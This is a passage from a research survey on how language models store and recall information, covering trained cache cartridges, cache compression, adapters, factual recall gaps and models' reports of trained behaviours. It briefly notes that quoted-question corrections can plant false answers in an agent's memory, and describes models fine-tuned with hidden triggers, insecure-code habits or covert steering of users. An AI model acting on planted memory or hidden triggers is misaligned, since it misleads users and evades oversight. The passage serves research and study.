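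Both changes to the training contribute to these results. Going back to next-token prediction while keeping the synthetic conversations lowered the translation score from 33.5 to 24.9 out of 100, and accuracy on LongHealth from 51.3% to 47.6%. Using all five kinds of instruction instead of a single general one raised the translation score from 24.1 to 32.0 and LongHealth accuracy by about five percentage points. It made no difference on the research papers, perhaps because most of those questions are about single facts. A cartridge may therefore work well for the kinds of question it was trained on and poorly for others.

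Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Having the model read the document takes far less compute, so training a cartridge is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same text.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) independently tested the published recipe on LongHealth records with Llama 3.1 8B and reported more modest results. The test used 6,200 to 8,100 generated conversations per record. The model scored 41.5% without any record, 48.7% with an untrained cartridge copied from the start of the record, and 59.2% after training. Training added 195 correct answers out of 1,000 but lost 90 that the untrained cartridge had got right. No cartridge size reached both Shepard's accuracy target and tenfold compression.

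### Answers to questions the document does not cover

The self-study formula sums errors only over conversations about the document, so nothing in the training keeps the model's other answers unchanged. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded cartridges and asked the model about unrelated subjects. The model's general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions got worse, and it more often invented quotations from the document or credited the document with answers it did not contain. The interference was greater than when the full document was in the context window.

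Models with cartridges also often answered questions as if the document contained evidence that it did not. A confident answer is therefore not enough to show that the agent has stored a fact. A tester should also ask about details missing from the document and check that the agent says they are missing.

Laguna and colleagues found two remedies. One is to mix general conversations into the training, using the model without a cartridge as the teacher. When these conversations made up 5% of the training data, they removed much of the interference, and answers to questions about the document got little or no worse. The other is a small program that compares each new question with the practice questions and loads the cartridge only when they are similar. It loaded the cartridge for more than 90% of the relevant questions and left it out for more than 90% of the unrelated ones. But when it leaves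 the cartridge out for a relevant question, the model answers without access to the document, much as an agent answers without a stored note when its search misses it.

### Compressing a cache before the questions are known

Because training takes hours of GPU time, much of the work in 2026 shrinks an existing cache without training. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, keep a small selection of the original keys and calculate new values for them. They also give each kept key *c*ⱼ a weight *w*ⱼ, roughly the number of original keys it stands in for. They choose the weights so that the *t* kept keys attract about as much attention as all *T* original keys *k*ⱼ did:

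Σⱼ₌₁ᵀ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ) ≈ Σⱼ₌₁ᵗ *w*ⱼ exp(*q*·*c*ⱼ)

The future queries *q* are unknown, so the researchers collect sample queries while the model repeats the text or responds to a few self-study prompts. They then compute the weights and values directly with standard equations. The method can shrink a cache by a factor of 50 in seconds or minutes, with little loss of accuracy on some texts.

How much the model loses depends on the task. In *ARC-KV* (2026), a related method, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about stories slightly better with 5% of the cache (at least 64.4%) than with all of it (63.9%). On RULER, which mostly tests retrieval of particular items hidden in long texts, the score fell from 96.6% to 73.9% at the same compression. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) reports a similar spread. Raising compression from fivefold to hundredfold lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 65.5% in one test and from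 71.8% to 48.4% in another. A story repeats its main points, but a document may give a date or an allergy only once. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that assistants almost never recalled a user's allergy when they compressed their cache before the question.

*Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (Shi, 2026) examines how programs choose which parts of the cache to keep. In a common method, the model reads the document and then processes a second text, the rehearsal. The program keeps the cache entries that received the most attention during the rehearsal and deletes the rest. The rehearsal is usually the same document, on the assumption that a complete rereading preserves the most. Shi found that the cache keeps what the rehearsal covers, so a complete rereading spreads the limited space over the whole document.

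Several experiments with Qwen3 8B on short RULER texts support this. When the rehearsal repeated passages that made up about 5% of a document, entries from those passages took up a fifth to a third of the compressed cache. In another experiment, the rehearsal was a list of facts that the model had copied from the document. The model scored about 95% or more on tasks where the list contained 96% to 97% of the facts needed. On two tasks where the list contained about 15% of them, it scored 0% and 6.5%.

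The loss came from what was rehearsed, not from a lack of space. When Shi rehearsed each question together with its correct answer, a cache of 5% of the original size scored 93.5, compared with 94.7 for the full cache. Rehearsing the whole document with the same method and size scored 37.8, and rehearsing the question without its answer scored 47.0. Shi attributes this to the model attending to the relevant entries only while it is producing the answer. This supports the account of self-study above, because self-study also includes both questions and answers.

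In practice, the future questions are unavailable. Shi's method, Attic-KV, has the model write its own questions and answer them with quotations from the text. It also adds some sentences that stand out from the rest. With 3% of the cache, Qwen3 8B scored 73.4, compared with 31.5 after a complete rereading and 96.5 with the full cache. But the method failed on two of the eight tasks with hidden facts, where it kept the cache entries for the answers no more often than chance. It can only protect facts that the model predicts someone will ask about.

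Choosing which facts to keep is harder with longer texts. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four compression methods on texts of 128,000 tokens, keeping the equivalent of 2,048 tokens. The methods scored between 6.9 and 10.3, against 69.4 for the full cache. HeadMem stores the text with compressed keys from 16 attention heads that are good at finding answers, which takes 290 times less memory than the full cache. When a question arrives, these heads select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread, so the design works like an external store searched with the model's own attention. On questions used during development, the selection contained the answer 80.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the word-matching formula BM25.

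### Personal facts in an adapter

An adapter changes the computation that the model applies to every input, whereas a cartridge adds vectors that the model can attend to or ignore. This may be why adapters interfere more with unrelated tasks. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters by self-study for comparison, the largest scored 45.3% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, while a cartridge of about the same size scored 54.3%. The best adapter also scored lower on LongHealth, with 47.3% against 55.6% for a cartridge. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) also warns that training a text into a model's parameters often damages its ability to follow instructions.

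Zhang and colleagues, whose formulas contrast retrieved text with trained parameters, also compared the two in an experiment. They invented 12 users, each with about 13,000 statements about people, places and jobs, and wrote questions that require combining between 2 and 10 facts. For example, to say which city Alice's husband works in, the agent needs to know that her husband is Bob, that Bob leads David's department, and that the department is in New York. One version of the agent, based on Qwen2.5 7B, retrieved 20 statements at a time. Another had a LoRA adapter trained on all of a user's statements, either by filling in missing words or by answering a question about each statement.

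The adapter alone performed poorly with every reasoning procedure the researchers tried, and longer training did not help. With step-by-step reasoning, the agent using retrieval by embeddings answered over 60% of the two-step questions but around 20% of the ten-step ones. The researchers then combined retrieved text with an adapter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with step-by-step reasoning. "Correct statements" means the researchers supplied exactly the facts required, and "word search" means the agent had to find them by matching words.

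| Memory | 2–6 steps, correct statements | 2–6 steps, word search | 7–10 steps, correct statements | 7–10 steps, word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.3 | 36.1 | 56.6 | 20.0 |
| Text and adapter trained on missing words | 65.8 | 31.9 | 47.9 | 19.0 |
| Text and adapter trained on questions | 62.7 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 17.0 |
| Text and one of several small adapters (HybridMem) | 70.2 | 36.8 | 56.3 | 23.2 |

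Adding a single adapter lowered every score, even when the correct statements were in the context window. Zhang and colleagues think the training damaged the model's reasoning. Their system, HybridMem, groups related statements, trains a separate adapter for each group and loads the one that best fits the retrieved text. It avoided most of the drop in scores, but it did noticeably better than retrieved text without an adapter only on the longest questions with keyword search.

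The adapter trained on questions had much narrower practice than self-study provides, so its poor results are compatible with self-study's success. It practiced on questions about one statement at a time, while self-study uses thousands of varied conversations about each text and a teacher that can see the text. All the test questions also required at least two facts, so the adapter may have failed to store the statements, or the model may have failed to combine them. Asking about single statements would distinguish these explanations. The experiment is evidence against this way of training an adapter, and weaker evidence against storing personal facts in adapters at all.

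### Adding and correcting information

A text file is easy to extend, but adding information to a trained cache requires more training. Shepard started with a cartridge for one patient and added 13 further records one at a time. Training only on the newest record took about a fifteenth of the compute needed to train a new cartridge on everything, but the final cartridge scored 37.5% on questions about all the patients, compared with 35.0% for a cartridge that never received the 13 records. Mixing in half of the earlier practice conversations at each step raised the score to 51.8% and took about half the compute of training a new cartridge.

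Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during new training, also affects agents that change their weights while they work. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in long text games and tested their knowledge of the game world and their memory of past events separately from their progress. Agents that fine-tuned themselves during play still suffered from catastrophic forgetting, although giving them a short-term memory helped.

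A developer could instead keep a separate cartridge for each text and load several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this successfully with pairs of company reports. In Shepard's test, two cartridges worked about as well as one, but accuracy fell by 26 percentage points with eight. About half of this loss occurred because each cartridge included its own copy of the marker that opens a text, which is easy to fix. Shepard also cites *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), where accuracy with 20 separately trained cartridges was 26.0% on questions with five options. It rose to 77.8% when the developers trained each cartridge with material from other documents in view.

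The way to update a saved memory that takes the least computation is to leave it unchanged and add a note with the correction. Shepard tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using texts in which one fact was out of date and questions that required combining that fact with another. The model used a single correction in only about a third of cases. The result was nearly the same with an ordinary, uncompressed cache of the old text, provided that the added correction had been processed with the old text in context, so the failure is not specific to saved caches.

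The model used the new fact in 44.4% of cases when the note only stated it, but in more than 92% when the note also quoted the question that the fact answered. The same effect appeared with trained cartridges. A correction seems to work best when it is already worded as an answer to the question someone will ask. However, the model also adopted a false value in 87.7% of cases when the note quoted the question, so anyone who can add notes to an agent's memory could use this wording to plant a wrong answer.

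## Facts stored in the weights

A model's weights hold far more facts than any cartridge or adapter, but they have no index. So the model can output a stored fact only if the question triggers the computation that retrieves it.

### How a model recalls a fact

A model that has learned about the rock band Oasis should continue "Oasis played their first gig at the" with "Boardwalk", a club in Manchester. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier findings on how this works. Attention in an early layer combines the tokens of a name in the vector of its last token, which then represents the whole name. Feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, use this vector to look up what the model has stored about the band and add it to the vector. Attention in a late layer then selects the information needed to continue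 the sentence, here the venue, and copies it to the position where the model produces the next token.

A feed-forward layer works much like attention. It turns a vector *x* into

*m* = Σᵢ *σ*(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where the function *σ* lets more of the value *v*ᵢ through the better *x* matches the key *k*ᵢ. But these keys and values are themselves weights, fixed in training, unlike those in the KV cache.

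Zucchet and colleagues watched this route form in small models trained on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. They then went through a long plateau, doing no better than a model with no knowledge of any individual, before they learned the details of each person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. A model therefore seems to need a working route for recall before it can store facts efficiently.

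### The reversal curse and varied wording

The lookup in the example starts from "Oasis". If someone asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the lookup has to start from the club instead. Sentences that name the band first train the model to produce "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but do little to train the reverse.

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. Golovneva and colleagues later found that training on reversed text as well removes the problem. Stronger models still show a milder version. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had stored. It recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

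Allen-Zhu and Li, who devised the biography test, found that models need to see a fact in enough different wordings to learn the fact itself rather than just a particular sentence that states it. They also found that mixing questions about some people into the training data makes facts about other people easier to extract.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the effect of practice with questions from the effect of learning the facts. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a short dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table gives the percentage of new capitals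 that each copy produced for each form of request. Neither copy had been trained on any of these forms except the first.

| Request | Earlier practice with statements only | Earlier practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
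| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The first copy had learned the new capitals as well as the second had, but it failed when a colon replaced "is". Its score on the fourth request stayed at zero even when it was trained four times as long on the new facts. Earlier practice also helped when it was about currencies or used wrong capitals. Averaged over the requests in the third and fourth rows, the score was 94.4% after practice with currencies, 68.1% after practice with wrong capitals, and 1.2% after statements alone.

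To check that the first copy held the missing answers, Jang and colleagues swapped its internal states at the last token before the answer. Replacing the state produced by "- Capital of X:" with the one produced by "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a request about a different country worked almost as well, so the swap was helping the model retrieve what it had stored rather than simply supplying the answer.

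The models were small and trained narrowly on artificial facts. A model that has read many kinds of questions should depend less on such details. The experiment still explains why practice with questions can make a stored text easier to report, as it did in self-study.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues measured the same difference in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using facts that were probably in the models' ordinary training data. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. They then filtered the questions with web searches and checked the suspicious ones by hand, which left 2,150 facts.

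Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a question follows the same text. Four more questions test knowledge without this context. Two are wordings of a direct question, whose answer comes later in the source text, and two are wordings of a reverse question, whose answer comes first. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

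Each model answered every question eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* incorrect, the question's grade is

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. With *E* for the two encoding questions about a fact and *Q* for the four knowledge questions, the definitions are:

The model encodes the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*.

The model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *Q*.

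The researchers tested knowledge both with and without thinking, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it has not stored.

A model's results on the Oasis fact could fit any of five profiles. With an encoding failure, the model cannot complete an article's account of the first gig, and it does not know the fact even with thinking. With a recall failure, it completes the article with "the Boardwalk" but names the wrong band when asked which one played its first gig there, even after thinking. With direct recall, it answers all four questions immediately. With recall by thinking, it gets the reverse question wrong at first but finds the answer after going over what it knows about the Manchester music scene. Finally, a model may fail to complete the article but still infer the right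 answers, for example from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there.

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
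| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25.8% and 33.7% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them (the sums of the second and fourth rows). Thinking recovered 58% of these for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65%. Gemma 3 27B, which was only instructed to reason step by step, recovered 21%.

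Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers had usually explained errors about rare facts by saying the model had never stored them.

### How large the recall gap is

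Knowledge is a much stricter standard than encoding, because it requires four successes out of four rather than one out of two. A model that passed each question with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.08² = 99.4% of the facts but know only 0.92⁴ = 71.6%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's actual results. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation does not show that the gap comes only from the definitions. Still, many "unknown" facts may be ones the model can state in answer to three questions out of four.

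Failures are concentrated on rare facts and reverse questions, which is better evidence of a real difficulty because a stricter standard alone would not produce this pattern. Wording seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates for bookish and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But these tests compare overall rates, so a model could still fail on the bookish wording of one fact and the conversational wording of another.

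Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them, but their figures for the Gemma 3 family imply that recall did improve with size. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model. Recall failures became more common, but the larger model also had far more stored facts that it could fail to recall. The implied share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%.

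A fact that a model can supply only inside a familiar passage is close to implicit memory, because it affects how the model continues a text but the model cannot state it when asked. The model can state a fact that it recalls by thinking, though this takes extra computation. Explicit memory also requires that the model can use the fact as a premise, and none of the ten questions tests this.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

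When the models could choose from four answers, however, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The model could also recognize the right answer with a connection in only one direction. When the options include Oasis, the name is already in the context window, so the model can look up Oasis, find the Boardwalk and see that it matches the question. The result shows that the model has stored the fact and can use it to judge an answer, but not that it has stored a second link, from the club to the band.

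In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked recognition and recall during training. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, each worded ten ways. To test recall, they asked the models for the cure. To test recognition, they gave the models a right or wrong cure and asked whether it was correct. The training included neither kind of question.

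In all the models, recognition developed before recall. For a time, a model could judge candidate answers well above chance but produce almost none of them, and this stage was not visible in the training loss. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but recognition declined slowly and levelled off. A plausible reason is that a yes-or-no judgment requires choosing between two outputs, while producing a name requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

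Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in newer models, using facts that public sources cover unevenly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often judge whether an older or less reported figure, such as a past basketball score, was correct even when they could not supply it themselves. This difference mostly disappeared for recent and widely reported figures. A tester who asks only open questions will therefore underestimate what a model has stored.

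### Hidden knowledge

A model might hold information about an answer that neither its answers nor its judgments reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure this. Take a question *q* and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number based on information from the model. The measure *K* is the proportion of pairs, each made up of a correct answer *a* and an incorrect one *ã*, in which the correct answer scores higher:

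*K*(*q*; *S*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)) / (number of pairs)

External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average *K* than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if it was missing. The first external score was the probability of the model producing the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct and measured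 the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is correct.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma was most likely to produce "BMW", with a probability of 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". "Volvo" was still more probable than three of the wrong answers, so scoring by probability gave a *K* of 3/8. Asking the model to judge each answer gave 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, for a *K* of 1.

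The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best external one, which is the relative difference between ranking 70% of pairs correctly and ranking 50% correctly. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Such failures also limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

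### Whether the probe adds knowledge

The probe was itself trained on correct and incorrect answers, so it might have learned the facts during that training. If so, its score would not be evidence about the model.

To keep the probe from learning the test answers in training, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions and removed any that appeared in the test. For relations such as marriage, where a fact can also be stated in reverse, they removed questions about people who were answers in the test. The probe is linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. It cannot have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from questions about other products. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, which would be surprising if the probe were learning facts from the questions.

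The probe could still have learned general signs of a correct answer, such as the kinds of names that tend to be right. The researchers made this harder by taking each wrong training answer from the model's own responses to the same question. Learning only which answers the model finds likely would not have helped the probe much, because the external probability scores already measure that.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the internal score was trained. Rescaling any one of the external scores would not change how it ranks the answers, but a trained combination of all three might do better. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and the study tried only three, with one wording per question. Some of the knowledge counted as hidden could show up in the external scores if the questions were worded better.

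Even if the probe adds no information of its own, its success shows only that a researcher can read the information from the activations. The model may be unable to use it, so hidden knowledge in this sense is not explicit memory. It may not be implicit memory either, because implicit memory has to affect what the model does.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking obviously helps with questions that require several steps, but the Oasis question requires only one. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for how thinking could help with such a question. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might make the stored answer easier to retrieve.

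With thinking, models trained to think became more consistently correct, which counts against variety being the whole explanation for them. Variety alone might lead a model that gave the same wrong venue eight times to give the right one twice among six different errors, but it would not lead the model to give the right one all eight times. Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but were less often right on nearly every attempt. For those models, variety may be most of the benefit.

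If thinking helps a model by letting it infer the answer, it should also help with facts the model has not encoded. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This favours the retrieval explanation, though not decisively, because a model that has not stored where Oasis first played may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

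Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. They found no sign that thinking helped more on questions labelled as requiring several steps or reasoning than on simple ones, though the comparison is rough because only about a tenth of the questions had those labels. Thinking also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, in one case nearly doubling it. Taken alone, that increase could also be explained by thinking making the answers more varied.

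Their main experiments tested what makes the thinking help. First, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text. But on the first set, the benefit declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

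Next, the researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. With thinking off, for example, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given the list of earlier kings it had recalled while thinking. Reciting such a list may help because it recreates the kind of passage the model learned the answer from, much as the Wikipedia text does in an encoding test.

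Recalling related facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the second set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because the model states more false facts on harder questions, but some of it remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

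Models do not automatically reason in the way that most helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on factual questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made them better at retrieving facts from their weights. The reasoning can be any text that helps the model produce the stored fact, even if it is not a logical argument.

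### Memory for where a fact came from

People can sometimes say where they learned a fact. The simplest version of this for an agent is to say whether an answer came from a document in the context window or from its weights.

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how models answer that question. A model could reread the document after answering and check whether it contains the answer, or it could use information it stored in the KV cache while answering. To test this, the researchers let a model answer normally, altered selected cache entries and then asked about the source. The changes affected what the model reported, so its report depended partly on a trace of the earlier computation, as in Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word "bread". Altering the same kind of information while the model was still answering changed which source it used.

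Earlier work had found such a trace without asking the model. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, then had them complete a sentence about the same fact. A classifier given only the activations predicted whether the model would follow the statement or its own memory, with accuracy reaching 87% for Pythia 1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the model holds information about the source, but it doesn't show that the model can report that information.

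Small differences in a request can also change whether a model answers from its weights or from the context. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in several ways. Changing only the wording of the request shifted how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A model's account of where it got one answer therefore doesn't reliably predict where it will get the next one.

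A language model can recall a fact more easily than where or when in training it learned that fact, because training changes shared weights and keeps no separate record of each document. A model may name Wikipedia as its source only because Wikipedia contains many such facts. To distinguish memory from a good guess, an experimenter could teach two copies of a model the same invented fact, one from a mock newspaper and the other from a mock textbook, and ask each copy for the source. If both gave the same answer, they would probably be guessing.

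Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact, then trained them on a new version with a different answer. The models then produced the new answer, but when shown either version, they often accepted it as correct. Learning one version after the other was evidently not enough to make the models reject the old one. However, the training text never said that the old answer had become false, and the researchers did not ask the models which answer was older.

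## Whether models can describe behaviours they learned in training

Models usually learn facts from sentences that state them, but they may learn a behaviour that no sentence in their training data describes. For example, an agent fine-tuned on logs that contain no Friday deployments may learn not to deploy on Fridays, though the logs never state that rule. If the agent can state the rule anyway, it has either put into words a pattern it saw only in examples or guessed correctly.

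### Models trained to take risks

Betley, Bao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to always choose a risky option over a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a larger reward over a guaranteed smaller one. The training examples never said which option was risky. Lindsey quotes an exchange from a new conversation without any examples. When the researchers asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", the model answered "Risk-seeking".

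Other models that had learned to choose the safe option could report that too. This comparison is an important control, because a model that always gave its usual answer could not be right in both cases. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models fine-tuned on insecure programs could also state "The code I write is insecure".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with open models. In one, a model learns to steer the user into saying a secret word that the model must not use. The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

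| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Adapter on all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82 | 85 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72 | 66 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 68 | 56 |

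The smallest adapter is so simple that one can see what it does. It changes the output *h* of a single layer from *Wx* to

*h* = *Wx* + *c* (*a*·*x*) *b*

where *x* is the layer's input, *W* its original weights, *c* a fixed scale, and *a* and *b* two trained vectors. The product *a*·*x* is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of the same vector *b*. That was enough to produce both the behaviour and the description of it, at least in the layer that worked best for each task.

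However, models do not usually give such reports. In *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes named their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time without an adapter trained to elicit the report.

### One vector behind the choice and the description

Wang, Engels and colleagues explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) how a model could describe a behaviour that its training never named. They trained an adapter on Gemma 3 12B to make the model choose risky or safe options, and recorded what the adapter added to the model's activations. The adapter added vectors along almost the same line for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they compared the vector from a model trained to make safe choices with the model's vocabulary, the closest matches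 included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. They then trained a single fixed vector in place of the adapter, and the model still described itself correctly.

One proposed explanation is that the model already had a general concept of risk, and training pushed its activations towards it. This would make the risky option more likely when the model chooses, and the word "risk" more likely when someone asks what it prefers.

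Lindsey takes this result as evidence that models' knowledge of their learned tendencies comes partly from a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. But the vector might instead make talk of risk more likely in any answer, no matter whom the question is about. A tester could check this by asking the same model how its user feels about risk. If that answer shifts as much as the model's description of itself, the description is not evidence of self-knowledge.

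A different control by Bozoukov and colleagues shows that the vectors do not make a model admit to just anything. A model given the vector for risky choices said in only about 20% of answers that it wrote insecure code, and when given the vector for insecure code, it described itself as risk-seeking in about 10%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Betley and colleagues had reported that models could detect that they had such a trigger. The new model showed the pattern of implicit memory, following the trigger almost perfectly on unseen examples but doing worse than the original model on questions about whether it had one.

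Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, separated behaviour from self-description more thoroughly. They took vectors from four small open models and added each one to the model both while it played a gambling game and while it answered a personality questionnaire. Vectors based on the model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but barely changed its questionnaire answers. Vectors based on descriptions of risk-loving people changed its questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations, but did not change its play in any.

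This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose vector also came from choices. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues trained on many kinds of scenario, whereas the vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues came from one game and kept only 7% of their effect in another. A vector that works across many scenarios may have to draw on the general concept of risk, which the model has words for, but a vector for turning over more cards does not have to.

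Training can also change how a model describes itself when the behaviour it learns is much broader than the training examples. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions, which makes models toxic in general. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings fell after further training reversed the toxicity. A shared concept could also explain this result, since "harmful" fits both the behaviour and the rating.

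### Reporting random preferences

A general concept helps less if the behaviour is arbitrary. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 imaginary buyers, each of whom chose between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The items differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each buyer a random weight *ω*ᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The buyer picks the item with the higher score

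*ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅

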